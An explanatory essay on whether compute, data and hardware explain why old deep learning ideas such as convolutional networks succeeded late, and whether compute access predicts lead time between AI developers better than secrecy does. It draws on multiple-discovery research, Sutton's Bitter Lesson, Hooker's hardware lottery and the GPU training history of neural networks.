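# Compute, data and the timing of deep learning ideas

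## The claim and the terms it uses

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are programs built from many layers of simple numerical units. During training, a computer adjusts the network's settings, called parameters, step by step to improve its outputs. Many of deep learning's central ideas are much older than its successes. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs described a convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small filter to every part of an image and can therefore recognise a shape wherever it appears. These networks came to dominate image recognition only after 2012, with far faster processors and far more labelled photographs.

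A common explanation for such delays is that the idea was sound but the equipment was missing. If so, rival AI developers who acquire the same equipment in the same year should get the same old ideas to work that year, and a developer would gain little by hiding its methods. The full argument has six steps.

1. Researchers proposed many key methods of deep learning years before the methods worked well.
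2. What the methods lacked was compute (the amount of arithmetic a developer can afford to run), data or model size.
3. Once these passed some level, any competent group could make the method work.
4. Rival developers pass that level at about the same time.
5. Rivals therefore arrive at the method together.
6. Access to compute therefore predicts lead time better than secrecy does.

Lead time is the time between one developer reaching a capability and a given rival reaching it. Secrecy means keeping a method from rivals by not publishing it, tightening security or placing limits on staff. The claim's early steps resemble the view in Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, but the last two go well beyond that view.

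Nothing in steps 1 to 3 puts two developers in the same year. Write T for the date on which a developer has enough compute, data and model size, and d for the time it then needs to get the method working, so that it arrives at T + d. For a leader A and a rival B:

lead time = (T_B − T_A) + (d_B − d_A)

The difference in T is a gap in resources, and the difference in d is a gap in know-how. If group A gets its processors three years before group B and both then need six months, they arrive three years apart, however ready the idea was. Simultaneous arrival (step 5) therefore depends on simultaneous access (step 4). It also depends on a strict reading of "any competent group", because two groups with equal resources from the same day can still finish two years apart if the method involves a trick that only one of them has found.

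Simultaneous arrival is not enough to support the conclusion about secrecy. If all rivals arrive together, there is no lead for compute or anything else to predict. A comparison requires developers whose compute differs, but step 4 puts them all at the same level. The two claims are compatible only if they concern different groups. Compute-rich developers, with as much compute as the largest laboratories, might pass the level together, and compute-poor developers, with roughly ten times less, might pass it later. Even then, someone has to measure how long a well-equipped rival needs to find a method it has not seen. Rivals also arrive together when they read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, and in that case tighter secrecy could make them arrive at different times. Whether they arrive "together" also depends on the time scale. A historian may treat two releases four months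 apart as simultaneous, but four months may be the entire commercial lead, and secrecy may account for all of it.

### Counting compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition of two decimal numbers. It counts a total, like kilometres driven; the speed of a processor is a separate figure, in FLOP per second. For a standard language model a simple formula gives a good estimate:

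training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. When the network predicts the next token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, mainly the operations that relate the tokens of a text to one another.

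OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10^23. A processor that sustained 10^14 operations per second would need about a hundred years for this, and a thousand of them would need a little over five weeks.

Experiment compute is the compute a developer uses to try out methods before or alongside the final training run, which produces a released model. Three hundred trials at one per cent of the final run's size use three times as much compute as the run itself. The "level" in step 3 is therefore ambiguous, because a group may have enough compute to use a method whose recipe it knows but too little to find the recipe.

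### Four senses of "ripe"

A ripe idea is one that competent groups can make work with the compute, data and model sizes now available to them, and could not before. In ordinary talk the word covers several conditions that an idea may meet at very different dates:

- **Conceivable:** a researcher can state the idea with the concepts of the day.
- **Testable:** some group can run an experiment large enough to tell a working version from a failure.
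- **Useful:** the method beats the alternatives on a task that people care about.
- **Affordable to exploit:** a developer can pay to train and run it at the size where the benefit exceeds the cost.

The intervals can be long. In 1935 the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan reported that inventions took an average of 176 years to go from the first thought to the first working machine or patent, another 24 to reach practical use, 14 more to reach commercial success and a further 12 to reach important use. The first average must rest on some very generous dates for the "first thought", but the order of the stages is plausible enough. Newton's theory of the Moon's motion is an example from pure science. Navigators badly wanted a way to find longitude at sea, and the theoretical framework of the *Principia* made his lunar theory possible. *Classics in Historiography of Science* explains that the accuracy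 of astronomical measurement then limited the theory, and that later workers needed new mathematics and several empirical corrections to get the right results.

The six steps draw on different dates in this sequence. Step 1 concerns when an idea became conceivable, step 3 when it became useful, and step 6 mostly who could afford to exploit it. A paper from 1989 is good evidence that an idea was conceivable by then, but weak evidence that a bigger computer alone would have made it useful in 1995, since other pieces may also have been missing. The interval between testing an idea and exploiting it also matters for secrecy. A laboratory that sees a method work at small scale, and expects it to be useful at a hundred times the size, can stay silent until the hardware arrives and then start with an advantage that did not come from compute.

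The claim could also be circular. If "ripe" just means "works now", and any group that fails to make a ripe idea work is judged incompetent because it failed, no failure could count against step 3. The claim has content only if both terms are defined beforehand. For instance, "ripe" could be defined by a specific compute level, and a group could count as competent if it has already trained models of comparable size with published methods.

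### Multiple discovery before deep learning

The idea that discoveries come when conditions allow, and to several people at once, is old in the sociology of science. Multiple discovery means that two or more groups reach the same idea or result independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, sociologists at Columbia University, published the classic list in their 1922 article *Are Inventions Inevitable?* According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries between 1420 and 1901 and found 148. The list includes the telephone (Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, both in 1876) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). To argue that inventions follow from their ingredients, Ogburn and Thomas noted that at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway, and asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not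 the electric railroad inevitable?" AcaWiki's summary of the article adds that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, but nobody can know them in advance, a qualification that people often omit.

Robert Merton, the American sociologist who did most to found the sociology of science, called independent repeated discoveries "multiples" and one-off discoveries "singletons" in his 1961 paper *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. He proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so singletons need a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, much of whose work stayed unknown after his death until others made the same discoveries. Merton still believed in genius, but he thought a genius does alone what many lesser scientists would eventually have done between them, so genius affects when a discovery happens more than whether it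 happens.

Merton defended the claim about singletons by pointing out that scientists worry constantly about priority. People who fear being beaten believe that rivals are close behind, so he argued that many singletons may be forestalled multiples, discoveries a rival would have made if no one had got there first. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. But it is evidence only of what scientists believed, and anxious scientists could easily overestimate how often a rival would really have made the discovery.

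Merton was more careful about inevitability than many who cite him. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools accumulate and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. He added that this holds only under conditions that nobody had yet identified well. Historians usually know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others tried and failed, so they cannot tell how many scientists, and of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton also warned that if funders cut "wasteful duplication" by giving only one grant per problem, the discovery may no longer be inevitable.

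The number of groups working on a problem strongly affects the chance that more than one will solve it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that each group has a 30 per cent chance of solving the problem within a year, independently of the others. With ten groups, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent, and the chance that two or more do is about 85 per cent. With three groups, the figures drop to 66 and 22 per cent. Few developers can afford the largest training runs, so the three-group case is more relevant to methods that can be discovered only through those runs.

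The compute argument is a special case of this theory, with a measurable quantity in place of Merton's accumulated "tools". The legal scholar Mark Lemley makes a similar argument about patent law in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He holds that two or more teams invented almost every significant technology at nearly the same time, and he lists new or cheaper starting materials among the causes. Cheaper computing would be one such material. The compute argument is more precise than the older theory's appeal to a ripe cultural moment, because a FLOP count can be checked against a date.

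### Whether the discoveries were the same, and how often they coincide

Discoveries look more alike the more loosely one describes them. This is a weakness of the lists of multiples, and it applies equally to AI. Ogburn and Thomas credit the steamboat to Fulton, Jouffroy, Rumsey, Stevens and Symington, but James Rumsey's boat moved by pumping a jet of water out of the stern, while Robert Fulton's had paddle wheels. An engineer who wanted to build either would call them two inventions, though the list counts them as one. The list also has the law of inertia as a discovery of Galileo, Huygens and Newton, who worked over several decades and were hardly unaware of one another.

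Claims of multiple discovery can be tested more strictly in mathematics, because a theorem has an exact statement and it is at least possible to settle whether two people proved the same one. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) disagrees with Merton's preference for sociological explanation and suggests that historians look at individual theorems.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to identify multiples across science using citation data rather than judgement. Merton's collection held 264 cases, and the largest later one, by Dean Keith Simonton, held 1,434 after a decade of manual searching. Li and colleagues looked for papers that displaced the same predecessor, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. They call two such papers "functionally equivalent" and count them as a multiple. In support, they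 report that strongly displacing papers share a field label with their most-cited reference 62 per cent of the time, against 1.5 per cent by chance. A shared field label shows that papers have a common subject, but is far from showing that they made the same discovery.

Their double helix example shows the difficulty. They count the 1953 papers on DNA by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling as independent proposals that both displaced an incorrect triple-helix model. Yet Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray evidence before they built their model. The two groups proposed the structure at about the same time partly because information had passed between them, which anyone arguing about secrecy needs to rule out.

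In deep learning, the loose description is often the name of a capability. For example, two laboratories may each release a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, but they may have trained the models differently. The laboratories are tied on lead time, which concerns capabilities. But the two releases are weak evidence that compute leads competent groups to the same method until someone compares the methods.

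A list of multiples is also selective. It can show that independent discovery happens, but not how often, because its compilers did not count the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. If the average project was half finished, the rate over a whole project would be about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where laboratories deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database before publication, more than one team worked independently on 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. For United States patents, the rate was about 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

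Clancy then asks what would happen if the discoverer dropped the idea. If someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it in any year, the chance that nobody does so for twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with Merton's claim that all discoveries are potential multiples, at least for ordinary papers. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance is constant and the same for every idea, and Clancy doubts both assumptions. Overall, he judges that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people already know to be important and uncommon for the rest.

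This supports the compute argument once the field knows that a method works well, because many groups will then pursue it and simultaneous discovery is likely. It weakens the argument for the period before that, when the typical idea may go decades without a second discoverer even if the hardware exists. When a developer releases a product, it also reveals to other groups that the method works well.

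The distribution of multiples suggests that a common cause raises many people's chances of making particular discoveries. If discoverers acted independently, each with a small chance of success, the number of discoverers per discovery would follow a Poisson distribution, in which high numbers are very rare. With an average of one discoverer, about 18 per cent of discoveries would have exactly two, 1.5 per cent would have four and 0.05 per cent would have six. Li and colleagues found far more large clusters than this model predicts, both in their own sample of 12,564 influential papers and in the collections of Merton and Simonton. The common cause could be new equipment or a paper that all the discoverers had read. In the citation sample, the members of every cluster share their most-cited reference by construction.

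## The bitter lesson and what it says about timing

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods which exploit computation end up far ahead of those that rely on human knowledge of the problem.

Sutton's argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers nevertheless work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, it would make sense to improve a program by building in what people know about the problem, and this does help for a while. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others. He names two kinds of method that seem to keep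 improving with computation: search, in which a program examines huge numbers of possible moves or solutions, and learning, in which it adjusts itself to data or experience.

Sutton's argument also assumes that building in knowledge gets in the way of using more computation, since otherwise a researcher could build in knowledge now and add computation later. He grants that the two need not conflict but says that in practice they do. Time spent on one is time taken from the other, researchers grow attached to their approach, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale up.

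He supports this with four historical examples. In chess, most researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game. IBM's Deep Blue instead relied on massive search with special hardware, and it beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge of the game. Some twenty years after Deep Blue, programs that combined large-scale search with learning from self-play made that effort irrelevant.

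Speech recognition followed a similar course. In the 1970s DARPA, a US Defense Department research agency, sponsored a competition in which some entrants programmed knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the product of a chain of unseen states and estimate the probabilities statistically. Deep learning later did better, with more computation and less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, simple solids known as generalised cylinders, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of distinctive image patches. Convolutional networks, which learn their own features, later replaced these methods.

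### From "ultimately" to a date

Sutton concludes that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen objects, in his notes on the essay, that "ultimately" could mean five, twenty or a hundred years. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess from the rules alone. He guesses, admittedly without evidence, that Deep Blue would have trounced a system built that way in 1997. If so, AlphaZero's method would have been the wrong choice for anyone trying to beat Kasparov then, even though it was better in the long run.

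To get a date out of the argument, one has to add numbers. Suppose that a general method overtakes its competitors at a compute level L, that a developer can afford an amount C today, and that the compute its budget buys doubles every h years. The developer reaches the level after

waiting time = h × log₂(L / C)

If L is a thousand times C and h is two years, the wait is about twenty years. For two developers with different budgets L cancels out, and the gap between them is h × log₂ of the ratio of their budgets. A developer with ten times the money arrives 6.6 years earlier, and one with 25 per cent more money arrives almost eight months earlier. Falling prices alone therefore bring rivals to the level together only if their budgets are nearly equal. (The calculation holds budgets constant; a poorer developer that raises more money can catch up sooner.)

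Sutton also does not explain who finds the method. He writes that the older speech research proved a waste of time when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Cheap hardware accounts for the computation, but someone still had to find the means, and he does not discuss how long that takes or whether several groups would find the same one. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he described AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, as in some sense merely a scaled-up TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro had trained by reinforcement learning in the early 1990s. But he added that AlphaGo also searched in a new way.

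Simultaneous discovery therefore requires premises that are not in the essay. The six-step argument already depends on rivals having equal access and equal know-how, but they must also all be working on the problem and believe that more computation will help. The last premise is doubtful because Sutton himself describes a field that keeps resisting the lesson. If only some laboratories accept the lesson, they will make the discovery first, even with equal compute.

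Nielsen quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who described OpenAI as a start-up betting that it knew "an important truth which is a secret", namely that scaling works. DeepMind had Google's money and a far larger staff, so on this account OpenAI's advantage was its conviction. The idea was not really secret, since Sutton had published much the same thing on the web. Branwen was an outsider inferring a company's strategy, so his account is only suggestive, but the better-resourced laboratory might have come second in this case.

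### The hardware lottery

Sutton treats computation as a single commodity that keeps getting cheaper. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, considers what kinds of computation the available machines do well. She uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

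Her main example is the neural network. Training one mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and many of those multiplications can be done at once. The general-purpose processors of the 1980s and 1990s mostly executed one instruction at a time and fetched data over a single channel to memory. Graphics processors, designed for games and animation, carry out many simple operations in parallel, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker compares a 2012 Google system that learned to classify cats on 16,000 processor cores with a 2013 system that did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors. She calls the arrival of suitable chips a fluke. Programming languages had a similar influence. LISP and Prolog, which AI researchers favoured until the mid-1990s, suited logical rules well but neural networks badly.

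This gives a different reason for rival laboratories to reach the same method at the same time. Laboratories that buy the same chips find the same methods easy to try and the same alternatives difficult, so they converge even on a method that is not the best. Convergence is a sign that the method is good if Sutton is right, but if Hooker is right, it may mean only that the laboratories use the same chips.

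Even using chips from different suppliers might not make much difference. Hooker describes capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as trouble with rotated objects. Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported in 2019 that capsule networks' unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on graphics processors and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, because engineers had optimised both for multiplying tables of numbers.

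Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have won on chips better suited to them, and Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to assess. To show that a worse idea won, someone would have to run the losing idea on hardware that may not exist. More recently, *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), a paper on designing chips and software together, warns that chips tuned to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, could lead developers to neglect text diffusion. A text diffusion model drafts a whole passage and refines it in several passes. This example doesn't help much, because most text diffusion models contain a transformer and the same chips therefore suit both.

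Research also shapes hardware. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so designers prefer operations with an assured market. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers anticipate new hardware and write algorithms for it before it is widely available. A laboratory that did this would be ahead of rivals with the same compute when the chips went on sale.

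### Objections to Sutton's cases

Sutton chose his four cases after the results were in, so they cannot show how often researchers gave a general method far more compute and saw it fail. The lists of multiple discoveries have the same limitation. Nielsen gives some examples that Sutton left out. Nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. In integer factorisation, which means splitting a large number into primes, better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more than faster chips.

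A defender can reply that these are not AI problems. Nielsen answers that this amounts to defining AI as whatever human understanding handles badly, which would make the lesson hardly a discovery. He also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who attributes rapid progress in protein folding and molecular dynamics to combining machine learning with known facts such as symmetries. Rezende thinks the lesson applies more where such knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. A defender could also reply that these hybrids will eventually lose too. That may be true, but unless the prediction includes a date, no hybrid's success could count against it.

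The winning systems in Sutton's list also contain a good deal of human knowledge. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, but it judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. In a paper that Nielsen quotes, three of its designers write that a rule about how pawns obstruct rooks was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

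The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar objection in *A Better Lesson*, published a week after Sutton's essay. The designers of convolutional networks built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks estimated that a network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the rest of the network's structure and label its training images, so in his view the human work has only moved elsewhere.

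Sutton partly anticipated this objection, since he mentions convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" as the only such notions left in modern vision systems. His defence can only be that the difference is one of degree, because convolution is a broad assumption about images and the network learns the features that researchers used to write by hand. Attention, the central operation of the transformer, assumes even less. It lets the network weigh each token of a text against the others, using weights it learns to compute from data, and it is not specific to language.

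Timing, however, depends mainly on how much compute a design saves. If the compute a budget buys doubles every two years, a design that needs a tenth of the compute makes the same result possible 6.6 years earlier, as would ten times the budget. A rival that lacks the design must find it, spend more or wait. An economist writing on Econlib in February 2026 similarly concluded that scaling works but its efficiency depends on human insight, so capital and labour remain complements. A reader, Brent Buckner, correctly replied that asking for better general learning algorithms does not refute Sutton at all, but whoever finds such an algorithm first still has a lead.

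Researchers who accept the lesson can also disagree about which methods it recommends, so two laboratories with identical chips could bet on opposite ones. Vincent Sitzmann, a computer vision researcher, has argued that 3D models of a scene are a hand-crafted representation of the kind Sutton warned against. Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) replies that 3D shape is a physical quantity that instruments such as CT scanners can measure, and therefore counts as raw data. It adds that 3D generation models such as TRELLIS needed fewer than a million 3D objects for training, while image generators use billions of pictures.

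### Twenty years of computer vision papers

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tried to measure whether computer vision had moved in the direction Sutton describes. They sampled about 200 papers a year from CVPR, a leading conference in the field, for 2005 to 2024. Three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) read each paper's title and abstract and scored it from 0 to 10 on how strongly it favored each of five things: learning over hand engineering, search over rules of thumb, methods that improve with computation, general methods over specific ones, and mathematical principles over imitation of human cognition.

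The scores for learning and for scalability rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. The score for search did not rise similarly, but this is hard to interpret because the instructions to the models listed gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, as a search algorithm. In a sample output, the abstract of the original transformer paper got 8 out of 10 for search, although the transformer does nothing like the search Deep Blue did.

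Yousefi and Collins also tested, year by year, whether papers closer to Sutton's view attracted more citations. For 2015, each extra point on the fifty-point score was associated with about 15 per cent more citations, and the score explained 17 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of citation counts. They conclude that the score became more predictive over time, but their figures look more like a peak around 2015. The score explained no more than 5 per cent of the variation in any earlier year, then 13 per cent in 2016 and 2017, 2 per cent in 2019, close to zero in 2021 and 9 per cent in 2024.

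The three models' scores agreed moderately well on four of the scales, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed poorly on mathematical principles, at 0.18. Yousefi and Collins acknowledge that no human expert checked the scores, and models trained on similar text may share the same errors. The scores also had the benefit of hindsight, because the models were trained on text written after it was clear which methods had won.

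The results suggest that many researchers in one field moved in the same direction within a few years. But the sharpest shift came after 2012, when AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on graphics processors, won the main image recognition contest by about ten percentage points. Because the whole field saw that result, the scores cannot be used to distinguish researchers who responded to cheaper compute from those who copied AlexNet.

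### Whether language models are an instance

In September 2025, Patel pointed out to Sutton that many people have used his essay to justify building ever larger language models. Sutton replied that whether these models are a case of the lesson is "an interesting question". He said they use massive computation and improve with it up to the limits of the internet's text, but they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them, which would make language models another example of an approach that relied on human knowledge and lost to a more general one. Later in the conversation, though, he counted their success among the victories of simple general methods, so his view is not entirely settled.

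Patel suggested that developers could start with a language model and then train it on experience, citing models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton considered mathematics a special case, closer to calculation than to learning about the physical world. He agreed that starting from human knowledge could work in principle, but said that in practice it had always turned out badly. AlphaGo complicates that claim. DeepMind first trained it on records of human games, and that version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, was stronger, but DeepMind did not publish it until October 2017. Starting from human games produced a weaker system about a year and a half sooner, which is a long time in a race between developers.

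Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson was an empirical observation about seventy years of history and "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

The computational linguist Anna Rogers doubts that the bitter lesson fits language even now. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes a "soft" reading, that methods based on human knowledge have historically done worse than methods based on computation, from a "hard" one, that scale is all a developer needs. She argues that language models depend on human knowledge because it is a large part of what they model. A Go program can keep producing new information by playing against itself, whereas facts and new uses of language have to keep coming from people. In her view, a model can learn the form of a summary from model-generated text, but that text cannot supply the facts. The objection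 is weaker for mathematics and programming, where software can often check an answer without human help. In other areas, a developer with enough compute may still have to wait for data.

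## Old neural network ideas and the hardware they waited for

The convolutional network is the standard example of an idea held back by hardware. More than thirty years passed between its first version and AlexNet. The training times and error rates that researchers published in that period are enough to check how much of the delay was due to hardware.

### From Fukushima to bank cheques

Kunihiko Fukushima designed the basic structure of the convolutional network in 1979 and published it in English in 1980 as the Neocognitron. Its layers alternate between detecting small patterns and shrinking the result, so later layers respond to larger shapes. Fukushima did not train it by backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error to calculate how each parameter should change. According to Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), Seppo Linnainmaa had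 already published backpropagation in 1970, and Alex Waibel combined it with convolution for speech recognition in 1987. LeCun then did the same for images.

*Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) gives a hardware reason for backpropagation's late arrival. From the 1950s to the 1980s, researchers mostly used artificial neurons that were either on or off, because on-off inputs require only addition, which took less computation than multiplication. Backpropagation needs neurons whose output varies smoothly, and these became practical only when workstations could do about a million multiplications and additions per second. Schmidhuber makes a similar point, estimating that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985.

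LeCun's 1989 network had 9,760 parameters. He trained it on 7,291 small images of handwritten digits, going through the whole set 23 times, which took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. The network then misread 5 per cent of the digits in a separate test set. Reading one digit takes about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions, and the backward calculation roughly triples the work, so the training compute was about 6 × 10^10 FLOP. GPT-3 took about five trillion times as much. (The formula based on parameters gives too low a figure here, because a convolutional network uses each filter many times on the same image.)

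By the late 1990s, LeCun reports, a commercial system based on his group's convolutional networks was reading between 10 and 20 per cent of all bank cheques in the United States. His colleagues at Bell Labs had also built special chips for such networks. One of them, ANNA, ran a network with 130,000 connections about 500 times faster than the best workstations of the time. It never reached a product, because the company chose software on ordinary signal processors instead. Convolutional networks were useful in the 1990s, but only for a narrow task, and a large gain in speed for that task did not lead to wider use.

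Most machine learning researchers lost interest in neural networks in the mid-1990s. LeCun gives four reasons: slow computers, few applications that justified collecting large labelled datasets, the effort of writing the software, and the reluctance of many institutions to share their code. A typical workstation performed about ten million operations per second, and training a simple digit-reading network could take weeks. He and Léon Bottou had begun writing their own neural network software in 1987, but outsiders could not freely use it until 2002. LeCun also gives several reasons for the revival around 2013: better methods, larger datasets, cheap graphics processors and open-source software.

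### Training on graphics processors

Until 2007, anyone who wanted to train a neural network on a graphics processor had to write the calculation as a series of drawing operations. A few groups did this, including one at Microsoft working on convolutional networks. In 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language for its graphics cards that resembles the widely used language C, which made the work much easier.

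In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) of Stanford trained deep belief networks on an Nvidia GTX 280, a graphics card sold for desktop computers. These networks learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. Published examples had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, but the group wanted 100 million. The card cut the training time for a network of that size from several weeks to about a day. Its speed advantage over an ordinary dual-core processor grew with layer size, from 13 times for a small layer to 73 times for the largest. They measured only speed, so their experiments don't show whether the larger networks were any better at a task.

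A group at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory in Lugano, used the same model of card for a different method. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained plain networks, without convolution, by ordinary backpropagation. Most researchers believed that this did not work for networks with many layers, but Cireşan and colleagues suspected that the networks might just need more training time than anyone had been able to give them. They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The best network had five hidden layers (those between input and output) and 12 million parameters. After 114.5 hours of training, it misread 35 of the test digits, or 0.35 per cent.

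They report a 40-fold speed-up for backpropagation, so the same run would have taken about six months on an ordinary 2010 processor. They also estimate that training one network took more than 10^15 parameter updates. At about six operations per update, that is at least 6 × 10^15 FLOP, roughly 100,000 times the compute of LeCun's 1989 network. A mid-1990s workstation would have needed about twenty years, so nobody could have obtained this result then, however well they understood the method.

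However, a better design had done almost as well on much weaker hardware. In 2003 Patrice Simard and colleagues had trained a convolutional network that misread 40 of the same 10,000 digits, without CUDA or a GTX 280. The plain network's advantage of five digits could easily be luck, so on this benchmark convolution made up for about seven years of hardware progress. In 2011 Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reduced the error to 0.31 per cent by combining several plain networks, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*.

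The Lugano group next ran convolutional networks on graphics cards. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) used newer cards, the GTX 480 and 580, and trained networks 10 to 60 times faster than on an ordinary processor. On NORB, a set of paired photographs of three-dimensional objects, one pass through the training images took 35 minutes on a card and more than 35 hours on a processor. Training needed only five passes, so it took about three hours instead of more than a week. The average error was 2.53 per cent, against 2.87 per cent for the best earlier system. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the error was 19.51 per cent, down from 20.40.

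Versions of this network, later nicknamed DanNet after Dan Cireşan, won four image recognition contests between May 2011 and September 2012, on subjects including Chinese handwriting, traffic signs and medical images. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet contest, which used 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. They had trained it for five to six days on two GTX 580 cards. If each card was 60 times as fast as an ordinary processor, a single processor would have needed almost two years. LeCun reports that the share of photographs whose correct label was not among the network's five best guesses fell from 25 to 16 per cent.

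AlexNet was larger than DanNet, but it ran on a card that the Lugano group was already using in January 2011, so hardware does not explain why most of the field adopted convolutional networks only after September 2012. LeCun writes that these networks had already set records in tasks such as pedestrian detection, but that computer vision researchers largely ignored them. After ImageNet, the Toronto group also released its code, and within two years almost everyone in the field was using convolutional networks.

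Raina and colleagues at Stanford and Cireşan and colleagues at Lugano published work using the same graphics card, the GTX 280, within about a year of each other. The Stanford group used it to scale up learning from unlabelled data, while the Lugano group used it to show that digit recognition did not need such learning. This is a small piece of evidence against the claim that equal equipment leads competent groups to the same method.

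### Schmidhuber's argument from the price of computing

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of all three Lugano papers, makes the broadest version of the hardware argument. In *Deep Learning* (2019), he claims that his group at the Technical University of Munich published the basis of much of modern deep learning in 1990 and 1991. His list includes a relative of the transformer, a method for training one network to imitate another, and two networks that learn by competing with each other. He writes that computers were then "about a million times slower per dollar" and that nobody could commercialise such methods until computers became faster.

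The figure of a million matches a rule that Schmidhuber gives in his later history, in a section headed "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" He starts from Konrad Zuse's Z3 computer of 1941, which performed about one operation per second, and calculates that computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since, or a million times cheaper over thirty years. Cireşan and colleagues, from his own group, had earlier put the gain at 100 to 1,000 times per decade. At those rates, computing would have become 10,000 to a million times cheaper between 1991 and 2011.

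If compute gets cheaper between an idea's invention and its wide use, that does not show how much of the fall in price was necessary. Schmidhuber's account of machine translation is an example. His group's best-known invention is the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. In 2001 the group showed that an LSTM could learn artificial languages that older statistical methods could not. Schmidhuber writes that compute "still had to get 1000 times cheaper" before Google Translate used LSTMs in 2016. But he would get the same figure by applying his rule for the falling price of compute to any fifteen-year period. Finding out how much compute the task needed would require training translation systems with different amounts and seeing where they begin to work.

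Researchers were also still developing the LSTM while computers were becoming fast enough for Google to use it. The first report appeared in 1995 and the main paper in 1997, but the version in general use dates from 1999–2000, when the group added a "forget gate" that lets the network clear its memory. An important training method for speech followed in 2006.

Schmidhuber has better evidence from a smaller case. In 1991 he proposed a method in which two competing networks learn to describe images, but at first he could test it only on toy problems. About five years later, when computing was roughly ten times cheaper, his group applied variants of it to images, and the networks learned edge and contrast detectors like those found in the brain. The same people had worked on nearly the same idea throughout, so cheaper computing is a plausible reason for the progress, although five years of thought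 may also have helped.

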